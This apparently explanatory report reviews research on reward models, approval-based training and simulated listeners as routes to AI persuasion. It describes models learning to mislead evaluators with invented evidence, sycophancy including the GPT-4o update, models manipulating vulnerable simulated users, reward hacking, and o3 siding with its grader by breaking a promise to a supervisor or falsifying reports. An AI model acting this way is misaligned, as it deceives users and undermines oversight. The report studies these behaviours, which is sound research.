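Christian and colleagues compared their ten reward models with people on answers that chatbots rarely give. Their human data came from a website where visitors see two things that have Wikipedia pages, such as "Bike lane" and "Sliced bread", and pick the one they rank higher. About 12,500 people had made 1.8 million choices. The researchers used the reward models to score the same items, which averaged about two words, as answers to the question "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

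The average correlation (Kendall's τ) between the models' rankings and people's was 0.29, with a range of 0.22 to 0.39. Kendall's τ is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones, so 0.29 means that a model and the public put about 65% of pairs in the same order. The models agreed more with one another, at 0.55, or about 78% of pairs.

People ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it around 320th on average. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but another ranked "Sports bra" first. The models also ranked "Black people" and several items about sex far lower than people did. Christian and colleagues suspect that training against harmful content causes these low rankings, because such words appear disproportionately often in the answers that people rejected.

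The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models because people saw pictures and answered a slightly different question, and visitors to the website were not a representative sample. Judging whether the universe is greater than sliced bread has little to do with judging whether an argument is sound. Still, the result shows that reward models with good scores on a standard benchmark can predict human preferences poorly when the answers are unfamiliar.

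The models agree with one another even in most of their errors, so a persuader would gain little by averaging their rankings. If the rankings follow the normal model used earlier, averaging all ten would raise the share of pairs ranked in the same order as the public ranks them from about 65% to only about 67%.

Reward models have even more trouble judging optimised answers. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", one reward model's highest-scoring single-token answer was "LOVE", at 4.6. A gradient search over three-token answers then found "LIFE" preceded by two stray asterisks and followed by a full stop, which scored 9.4. Interpreted as Bradley–Terry scores, these numbers imply that more than 99% of people would prefer the second answer. Christian and colleagues did not test this on people, but it is hard to believe. Many other answers from the search were ungrammatical,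 and some contained emojis.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used more natural text and did collect human judgments. The researchers had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. In one jargon example, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models and three general-purpose language models acting as judges.

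The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The reward models disagreed with people least on list formatting, about 15% of the time, because people liked lists too. On jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than 50% of the time, which is worse than chance. The language models used as judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

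These conflicts partly reflect how reward models learn. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. They may have chosen it for another reason, such as better content, but a reward model can learn to favor the jargon itself. Across all five features, the presence of the exaggerated feature correlated at 0.36 with one strong reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's.

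A persuader that optimised against these reward models would learn to write vague, jargon-filled arguments that readers dislike. It would also learn to use lists, which readers do like.

Developers can correct some of the flaws that people don't share. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on examples in which the exaggerated answer was the worse one. The models' preferences then conflicted with people's in 32.5% of cases, down from 39.4%. Conflicts fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness but rose slightly for flattery and lists. The models' scores on the standard benchmark barely changed, so the benchmark missed both the original problem and the improvement.

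The human verdicts in this study are noisy because each rests on only three people, so some of the conflicts may not be model errors. The participants also chose the better of two short answers, and nobody was trying to change their minds. Similar gaps appear in judging videos, a task even further from arguments. In *IsoVRBench* (2026), people outscored the best of nine reward models on every kind of deliberate damage to videos, although in two cases the difference was within the margin of error.

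### Particular people

An ordinary reward model predicts the average person, but developers can adapt one to an individual. Barreto and colleagues assume that people care about the same underlying features of an answer and differ only in how much weight they give each feature. The score that person h gives to an answer y to prompt x is then

r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y)

where φ is the list of features and w_h the list of that person's weights. The developer learns the features from many people's choices, with a label showing which choices came from the same person. For a newcomer, the features stay fixed and the developer has to estimate only the weights, which takes just a few of her comparisons.

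Suppose one feature roughly measures how many statistics an argument contains and another how many personal stories. If a reader repeatedly chooses the version with a story, the model gives stories a larger weight for her and can then predict her choice between two arguments she has never seen. In pooled tests, the persuader had to guess in advance which characteristic divided its readers. This method partly avoids that problem because the model learns the dividing features during training, though they may not correspond to anything a person could name.

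Barreto and colleagues also worked out what kind of data this needs. If the number of people is fixed, collecting more choices from each one never eliminates the error. Adding people reduces it roughly in proportion to one over the square root of their number, so halving the error takes about four times as many people. For a fixed number of comparisons, their bound on the error is lowest when each comparison comes from a newly sampled person. A platform with millions of users who each click occasionally has roughly this kind of data.

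In their experiments, adapting the model helped more when there were more raters and when the raters' preferences differed more. When people agree, adapting doesn't help and can slow learning. The method also assumes that a newcomer's tastes are a mixture of tastes in the data, which may not be true of someone with unusual reasons for believing things.

Language models have more trouble learning about individuals from real conversations than from simulated ones. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, tested whether models could learn about 50 real users from their past chats and use what they learned to write better replies. The models often inferred too much from little evidence. One inferred from a single translation request that a user was learning French. In another case, a model took a fictional cover letter as evidence that the user had worked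 in marketing for five years. Real conversations led to 22% more personal details that annotators judged doubtful or wrong than simulated conversations did.

The models also rated 20% to 40% more of these details as relevant to a new prompt than people did. In 54.6% of cases, people judged the personalised reply no better than a generic one, although language models acting as judges widely rated the personalised replies better. When Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on the human ratings, the reward models' predictions correlated only modestly with people's ratings.

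Some of these failures look fixable. A small classifier trained on human annotations could flag doubtful details, and in a small test, asking the language model to revise the flagged ones raised the share that people accepted from 58% to over 90%. But human annotators agreed only moderately about which details were justified, so part of the difficulty is that people's judgments differ. The annotators were also judging other people's conversations, both for whether details were justified and for whether they were relevant to new prompts, while a persuader would need to predict the user's own reaction.

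Persuading a reader is also different from giving her a reply that suits her. A reply can suit her by using her favourite programming language, but to change her mind about a tax, a persuader would need to know which facts she already accepts and whom she trusts. Reward models that learn from disagreement would help only partly. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* describes a method that predicts a spread of scores as well as an average. The spread could show a persuader that an argument will divide readers, but not which side a given reader will take. A persuader could instead prompt a language model to play the part of that reader.

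### Approval and belief

People can approve of an argument that doesn't persuade them, or be persuaded by one they dislike, and approval data usually record only the approval. One exception is the set of verdicts Wen and colleagues used to train one of their reward models, which came from earlier readers who had to decide which answer was correct.

Designers of health campaigns have faced a similar problem for decades. Before running an anti-smoking advertisement, they often show several versions to members of the public and ask how persuasive each one is. O'Keefe, who studies persuasion, reviewed 151 pairs of messages that had both ratings like these and a measure of actual effects, such as changes in attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The message rated more persuasive had the larger effect in only 58% of pairs, which was not significantly better than chance.

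Under the normal model, 58% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25. A persuader that could predict people's ratings perfectly would gain only about 0.4 standard deviations by using them to choose among 12 arguments, compared with 1.6 if it could predict the actual effects perfectly. Errors in measuring those effects probably make the ratings look somewhat less predictive than they are. With 151 pairs, the true percentage could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 66%.

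Defenders of such ratings cite a meta-analysis whose evidence looks much stronger. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes. O'Keefe objects that this correlation compares people, but choosing a message requires comparing messages.

Ratings can correlate with belief change across people and still misidentify the more persuasive argument. Suppose three people read argument A, rate it 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and change their beliefs by 3, 5 and 7 points. Three others read argument B, rate it 3, 5 and 7, and change their beliefs by 4, 6 and 8 points. Across all six people, ratings and belief changes have a correlation of 0.83, because people who rated their argument higher tended to change their beliefs more. But A has the higher average rating and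 B changed beliefs more on average, so a persuader who relied on ratings would choose the less persuasive argument.

Measuring attitudes works better. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* examined 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message and found very similar differences between versions whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The failure therefore seems specific to asking people how persuasive a message is. A company could ask users what they believed before and after a conversation and train a reward model on the answers. That model would probably be a much better proxy for persuasion than one trained on thumbs-up clicks.

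Ratings and attitudes can also respond differently to the same event. In Wei, Qu and colleagues' *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), 24 people in virtual-reality headsets each had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In two of the conversations, the chatbot secretly or openly received measurements of their heart rate and pupil size, and instructions to adapt to them. Before participants knew, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the measurements. After the researchers told them, the difference fell to 0.33 points.

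The effect on attitudes showed no clear sign of falling as well. Across the whole study, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without them. But the study was too small to rule out a sizeable fall, and the disclosure always came halfway through, when people may also have been getting tired. If the pattern holds up, scores from a reward model trained on the ratings would show disclosure removing most of the chatbot's advantage, even though the chatbot was still influencing opinions.

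Approval may still help predict belief. People often approve of an answer because they think it is true, particularly when they asked a factual question. The link is probably weaker when an argument opposes something they already believe, since they may dislike the argument even if it persuades them.

### What the trained system learns

Developers use the reward model during training but usually do not build it into the chatbot they release. The chatbot keeps only the changes that training made to its own parameters. It may have learned only habits that earn high scores, such as using lists and sounding confident, without any representation of the people whose judgments shaped those scores. Or it may have learned something closer to a working model of how those people judge.

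Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe in *Eliciting latent knowledge* how training could produce such a model. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a security camera will show. Its developers want it to answer questions like "Is the diamond still there?", so they train it on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence.

Two ways of answering would fit those labels. One, which they call a direct translator, reports what the system itself has inferred about the diamond. The other, a human simulator, predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as the answer. The two give the same answers as long as people can tell what happened. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator says the diamond is gone, while the human simulator says it is still there.

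Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. Suppose 3% of the training videos show fakes that fooled the people labelling them. The direct translator correctly reports these as fakes, so training penalises it for not matching the labels, while the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and gets a perfect score. This applies only to mistakes that follow from how people see and reason, because even a perfect simulator can't predict random slips.

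In the reading task, a human simulator would predict which answer a reader with three minutes would accept. It would therefore do well on belief, the hardest of the four tests for a reward model. A chatbot that contained a human simulator could practise on it as a surrogate for the reader, but would still have to use it to choose arguments. Whether training on approval makes false answers more convincing to real evaluators is a separate, empirical question.

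Christiano and colleagues present the human simulator as a way their training plan could fail, but don't predict that it will. They find it plausible that a system would learn direct translation instead, since it has already worked out what is going on and may only need to report it. They say it isn't obvious which of the two training would produce, even if the labels contained no mistakes.

Some evidence suggests that trained systems represent whatever grades them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results on two of its models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was tracking a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation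 of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered the reward it earned.

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI measured whether such knowledge affects what a model does. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four stages of a capabilities training run with no safety training. They made pairs of copies of each version and trained each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewards one style of code and that users or OpenAI's leadership prefer another. For the other copy, the documents swapped the two styles. In both cases, a model that aims to please its grader would use the style the grader rewards, while one that ignores its grader would use the style the users or the leadership prefer.

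Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, on average across 14 coding tests. The increase was clear on some tests but small or uncertain on others. When the documents instead set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against a fictional European law, the results changed little over training. This suggests that the model had become more responsive to its grader in particular, not to instructions or authority in general.

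The researchers then made the model choose between honesty and finishing a task. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could complete the task only with that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
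| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over training. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. When the documents said honesty would be rewarded, the late version was also more honest than the early one. Observers who tested only that condition would have concluded that training had made the model more trustworthy.

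Models that had learned to cheat for reward showed the same tendency more strongly. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. Similar training increased the shift in Kimi K2.5 much less, from 2 to 15 points.

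These results concern a model's motive to persuade more than its skill at persuading. The grader in the documents was an automated program that checks code, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. They suggest that a chatbot trained on human ratings may be most sensitive to what is rewarded in conversation, but they did not test this. Their documents stated what the grader rewarded, while a chatbot talking to a person would have to infer what that person finds convincing.

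## Does training on approval make false answers more convincing?

Training on approval can make false answers more convincing, at least when a system can't easily win approval by being right. The most direct evidence comes from Wen and colleagues, who trained models using stand-ins for human judgment and then tested them on real people. Critics have since found problems in the training that limit what the experiment shows. Most evidence from chatbots in everyday use concerns flattery, which wins people's approval but doesn't necessarily change what they believe.

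### From a training reward to real evaluators

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards: correctness, which is what developers want; the human rating, which is one person's judgment, usually a hurried one; and the training reward, which is the score from a surrogate for the human rater. They expected that training a model on the scores of a surrogate with human weaknesses could raise human ratings while correctness stayed the same.

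For the reading task, the researchers taught a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 to imitate existing answers and arguments. They then trained it further in two ways, once against the reward model based on earlier readers' verdicts (about 8,500 examples) and once against the one based on Chatbot Arena votes (about 38,700 comparisons). For the programming task, a DeepSeek model of the same size wrote Python programs. A program earned the training reward by passing the two simplest tests for its problem, but it counted as correct only if it passed all of them, 34 on average.

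The 35 readers were freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and had three minutes per question. The ten programmers were engineering and computer science students. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. In each task, people judged the answers that the model gave to 250 questions before and after training, without knowing which version had written each answer.

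| | Reading, reward from readers' verdicts | Reading, reward from Arena votes | Programming, two-test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Evaluators whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

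Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment, reports a drop of 1.8 points with the Arena reward.

In the first column, approval rose by only 6 points, although readers accepted wrong answers 24 points more often. If about half the answers were correct both before and after training, readers would also have accepted correct answers roughly 10 points less often. After training, they were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two options, which is worse than random guessing, but a developer who looked only at approval would have seen a modest improvement.

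The false acceptance rates are based on about 100 questions per column, but increases of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be due to chance. The evaluators also kept trying. Readers used their full three minutes with both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

### Other people's votes, other people's tests

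The Arena result matters most for a persuader that has only a surrogate, because at least in this experiment, the persuader needed no feedback from the people it went on to mislead. Arena's voters were different people, who chose between replies to their own prompts rather than checking arguments about a long passage. Training on their votes still raised false acceptances by 23.5 points, almost as much as training on verdicts about the task itself.

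The two-test rule for programs was a much simpler stand-in for human judgment, but it agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with one another. In the final study, evaluators wrote three to five tests that the model never saw. Some of its incorrect programs still passed all of them, while the untrained model's incorrect programs typically failed the first.

### How the answers misled people

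Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the untrained version's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. One question was about the effects of redirecting funds to open-access journals, which are free to read. The trained model defended the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of statistics, including a claimed gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. The evaluator agreed and cited the statistics as a reason. In other cases, the model quoted real lines from the passage selectively, which could mislead even readers who checked them.

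The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. Before training, they sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which readers easily noticed. After training, their mistakes about cause and effect were harder to spot.

After training, the model's incorrect programs were harder to read. They used fewer helper functions (short named pieces of code that do one job each) and had more complicated branching, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

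These changes may be hard for developers to detect. Wen and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise incorrect programs from a model's internal activity. The classifier did little better than guessing, although a similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### A model rewarded for being right

To test whether the training reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward and had people judge the answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than it had with rewards that stood in for correctness.

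In the reading task, this training rewarded only the choice of answer, so it did not push the model to improve its arguments. Readers often found the arguments unconvincing and said they were unsure. The programmers became more confident, and their confidence better matched whether the programs were correct. Reinforcement learning made errors more convincing here when answers could earn the reward by merely looking right, but it does not have that effect on its own.

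### Time limits, small models and few evaluators

Readers had three minutes for a passage of nearly 4,000 words, enough to read about a fifth of it at 250 words a minute. Even before the model was trained on approval, their verdicts were wrong more than 40% of the time, so they had little ability to resist a misleading argument. With an hour, they might have caught most of the invented quotations. But approval data often come from people in more of a hurry. Wen and colleagues note that public ratings often come from anonymous, untrained users who spend perhaps a minute on a comparison.

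The small number of evaluators is less of a problem than it looks, at least for the reading task. Most readers got worse, and the average increase in their error rates was clearly significant (p = 0.003 for both reward models). The evidence from the ten programmers is weaker (p = 0.049). The researchers had trained 45 readers and dismissed ten who were very inaccurate, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued. Less careful people might have been easier to mislead.

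The models are small and old by current standards. A model released in late 2026 would presumably answer nearly all of these reading questions correctly and have few errors to defend. But developers also use such models for work that is much harder to check, and a more capable model could write better defences of the errors it makes. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

### What the models could not see

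Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the training code and argued that major bugs may explain much of the result. In the reading task, the program kept only about the first tenth of each passage. By their estimate, this left too little text for the model to answer the question in nearly nine cases out of ten. The reward models were given the question, both answers and the argument, but none of the passage, so they couldn't have identified the right answer either.

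When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training with the Arena reward, the reward rose and correctness fell slightly, as before. But the resulting models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, so they had almost stopped choosing answers and were learning only to argue for them.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Correctness rose to over 70%. In another run, they kept the new model and prompts but went back to the shortened passages. Correctness stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose.

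The original researchers replied that the missing passages were a deliberate simulation of weak supervision, because people with little time can't check a long text against every argument. They added that training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that they had never explicitly rewarded deception. Their simulation reasonably describes some real supervision. But their paper presented the training as standard practice and did not mention that the reward models lacked the passage, so readers couldn't know how much the result might depend on its absence.

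The corrected experiment does not show that approval training leaves people harder to mislead. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, and a model can become more accurate while its remaining errors become more convincing. Suppose a model's correctness rises from 49% to 72%, and people's acceptance of its wrong answers rises from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original study. Out of 100 answers, people would then accept about 20 false ones instead of 24, even though they would be more likely to accept any given wrong answer.

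The reading experiment is therefore better evidence about a persuader than about ordinary chatbot training. In it, a system that mostly didn't know the truth optimised its arguments to persuade a surrogate for human judges that couldn't check them. A human advocate assigned to one side of a case is in a similar position.

The programming result has fewer of these problems. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but the critics would still be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. However, the reward in that task was a hand-written rule, and most reward models are harder to satisfy than its two simple tests.

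### Further evidence from training

Later experiments with other reward signals have found that training can increase both ratings and misleading language. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF increased the share of answers that received a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On a set of questions about products, it also substantially increased four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression). The increases were smaller on political questions, ranging from about 4% for paltering to 10% for weasel words. These figures measure what the model wrote, not whether people believed it.

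Feedback from ordinary users may create stronger incentives to mislead than feedback from paid evaluators, who can be told to check the facts. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on positive and negative feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when that earned better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else, so an average over all users could easily miss the behaviour. Real people might not have responded as the simulated users did.

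Carroll is also one of the critics of the reading experiment. The critics accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that user feedback has already caused this problem in a real product. They question how strong the incentive is when developers train on the judgments of paid evaluators.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case in a real product is the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. According to OpenAI, it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

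The company had tested the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. The update also did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision. As in the experiment, the people deciding whether the model had improved relied heavily on approval.

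It is unclear how much of the change came from training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its fuller account lists several changes, including changes to memory and to how recent the data were, that had each looked beneficial on their own. OpenAI thinks the user ratings probably amplified the shift but did not publish an experiment that isolated their effect. It also did not report measuring whether users came to believe more false things.

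Theory gives good reasons to expect user ratings to have this effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes conditions under which a bias in preference data biases the reward and then changes the trained model's behaviour. A slight preference for agreeable replies could teach a reward model to reward agreement itself, much as a slight preference for answers with jargon seems to have led to jargon being rewarded.

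Flattery persisted after OpenAI withdrew the update. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models with people who had answered the same requests for personal advice. The people endorsed what the writer had done in 39% of cases, and the models did so in about 86%. The study also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer they were not at fault in 51% of these cases.

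### Approval without belief change

Someone who already believes a claim may reward a chatbot for agreeing, even though it hasn't changed their mind. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the readers had told the model nothing about their opinions, so it could win their approval only by making its own answer look right.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured approval and opinions separately. Two hundred people each discussed three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same chatbot. One version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, another to be mildly agreeable, and a third to be strongly agreeable. The fourth had no special instructions. In a separate test where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, compared with 59.6% for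 the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the strongly agreeable one.

People were less satisfied with the accuracy-first version than with any of the other three, and rated its respectfulness at 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the most agreeable version. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn to score the agreeable versions higher. But people changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions, in 36% to 39% of discussions.

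Counting changes of opinion can miss people becoming more certain of what they already think. In the same study, people moved away from the neutral point in 19% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 26% to 28% with the other three. They lost confidence in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% with the version that had no instructions. With only about 50 people per version, these differences are uncertain. Naveed and Fain also point out that the versions differed in warmth and tone, so people may have disliked the accuracy-first chatbot's way of disagreeing more than the disagreement itself.

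Agreement had a clearer effect on belief when people discussed their own behaviour. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering chatbot or one more willing to question them. Afterwards, those who had talked to the flattering one rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. The flattering chatbot won more approval and also shifted beliefs, but in a direction that most of these people probably favoured from the start.

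*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how agreement can strengthen a belief even in someone who reasons well. Suppose a woman thinks there is an even chance that a diet works. She tells a chatbot that she believes it does, and it gives her three success stories. If such stories are twice as common when a diet works as when it doesn't, and she assumes the chatbot picked cases at random, each story doubles her odds. After three, they are 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%. But the chatbot chose the stories to fit her belief and would have found three whether or not the diet works, so her odds should not have changed, even if every story is true.

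Chatbots that flatter people can also give them information that pulls them away from their initial views. In an experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, on matters such as investments, donations and public policy. They first said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or decided without one. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet the conversations brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. On questions with correct answers, people who used the chatbot were also slightly more accurate.

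Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite, that the chatbot would push people further apart. Instructing the chatbot to be more sycophantic weakened the moderating effect, but even that version did not leave people significantly further apart than having no conversation.

The results are compatible because the comparisons differ. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a more critical one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering chatbot with no chatbot. A flattering chatbot can be worse at correcting people than a critical one and still leave them better informed than no chatbot would. People may also be more open to counterarguments about an investment than about whether they wronged a friend.

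More flattery doesn't always win more approval. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people considered the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and Naveed and Fain found that making their chatbot even more agreeable did not significantly raise its ratings. Training on approval may therefore stop rewarding extra agreement fairly soon, but there is no similar reason for it to stop rewarding wrong answers that look right.

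## Can simulated listeners stand in for real ones?

Simulated listeners are fairly good at predicting which of several ordinary messages will work best on average. They predict less reliably how a conversation changes someone's mind, and a persuader that practises on them may learn tricks that work only on language models. Three studies from 2026 built simulated listeners or trained persuaders on them, but none tested the resulting persuaders on people.

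### Practising on a language model

A developer prompts a language model to play the listener, often with a description of a person's opinions or temperament. The developer tests a persuader's arguments on this simulated listener, and either keeps the arguments that work or trains the persuader to produce more like them. The developer then tests the selected arguments or the trained persuader on people. Unlike a reward model, a simulated listener can generate the listener's objections and updated opinion.

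A simulated listener removes the two main obstacles to querying people. The developer can run as many conversations as it can pay for, and can return the listener to any earlier point. To compare two answers to an objection, the developer copies the conversation and continues each copy with a different answer. The remaining limit on the persuader is how closely the simulated listener resembles real people.

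Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, show how closely researchers can track a simulated listener's response to persuasion. They gave a language model playing the listener hidden instructions about why it resisted a proposal, such as a firm belief or a dislike of pressure. After each of the listener's replies, they copied the conversation and asked the copy three yes-or-no questions, including whether it felt more open to the proposal than before. They recorded how much more probable the model made "yes" than "no", then deleted the copy so that the listener had no record of the questions. The persuader received a reward whenever these scores rose and a larger one if the listener agreed to the proposal.

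The most successful version of the persuader was a small model with 4 billion parameters, trained on about 3,800 practice conversations. In 120 new scenarios, it won full agreement 52.5% of the time, compared with 25.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of five models without this training. In a smaller set of scenarios with two listeners it had never practised on, it won full agreement from GPT-5.6 Luna 75% of the time and from Claude Haiku 4.5 45% of the time. Its skill therefore transferred to other language models, but Liu and colleagues leave open whether it would transfer to people.

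Even within the simulation, the persuader could learn to improve the listener's answers without getting it to fully agree. When the researchers doubled the weight on the three questions, the listener's answers ended up just as favourable, but the listener fully agreed in only 30% of scenarios.

### Predicting message experiments

The best evidence for simulated listeners comes from experiments in which people read something and then answer survey questions. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 American survey experiments with 476 measured effects and about 105,000 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate the answers of a representative sample of Americans. The simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. The correlation remained high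 for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization alone does not explain it.

If a correlation of 0.85 held among drafts of a single argument, choosing the best of 12 would gain about 1.4 standard deviations, close to the 1.63 that perfect prediction would gain. The real figure is probably lower. The 476 effects come from experiments on many subjects, and GPT-4 may have done well partly by identifying which kinds of experiment produce large effects. A persuader has to rank messages that all serve the same purpose, which is closer to predicting the results of a megastudy, an experiment that compares many interventions at once. In a second collection, made up of 15 megastudies, the correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

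According to Bickley's commentary on the published study, GPT-4 also predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Doubling every prediction doesn't change how the messages rank, so the overestimate matters only if the persuader is deciding whether any of them is worth sending.

The researchers also tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to lower people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model that refuses to write such posts may still help someone pick the most harmful ones from an existing set. This is best-of-n selection from posts that other people wrote, and safeguards that only stop a model from writing harmful messages would not prevent it.

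Training a model on the results of past experiments can improve its predictions. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, used 2.9 million responses from about 400,000 participants in 210 experiments. After this training, their best model matched the distribution of people's answers 36% more closely on studies it had not seen.

### Predicting who will respond

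Simulations are less dependable when the effect of a message depends on who receives it. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of main effects but only 47% of interactions. A main effect is the average difference a message makes. An interaction means that the difference depends on something else, such as the reader's age or whether she has already heard the opposing case. A persuader that used GPT-4 to match arguments to readers would have relied on it to predict interactions, which it reproduced less often.

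Simulated people can also be too stereotypical. In the Pew Research Center study *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) found that simulations exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. If a simulation shows almost every young listener accepting an argument and almost every older listener rejecting it, a persuader will overestimate the benefit of targeting by age. It may also discard an argument that would have persuaded a sizeable minority of older listeners.

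More detailed descriptions have not solved this problem. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study in which "digital twins", simulations of particular people, did not yet replicate those people's views.

### Following belief through a conversation

A simulated listener can start a conversation with realistic opinions and still change them for unrealistic reasons. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) checked for this by having GPT-5 argue with people about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid". People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after each of GPT-5's messages and at the end. About half barely changed their ratings. The rest shifted a lot early on, then partly drifted back.

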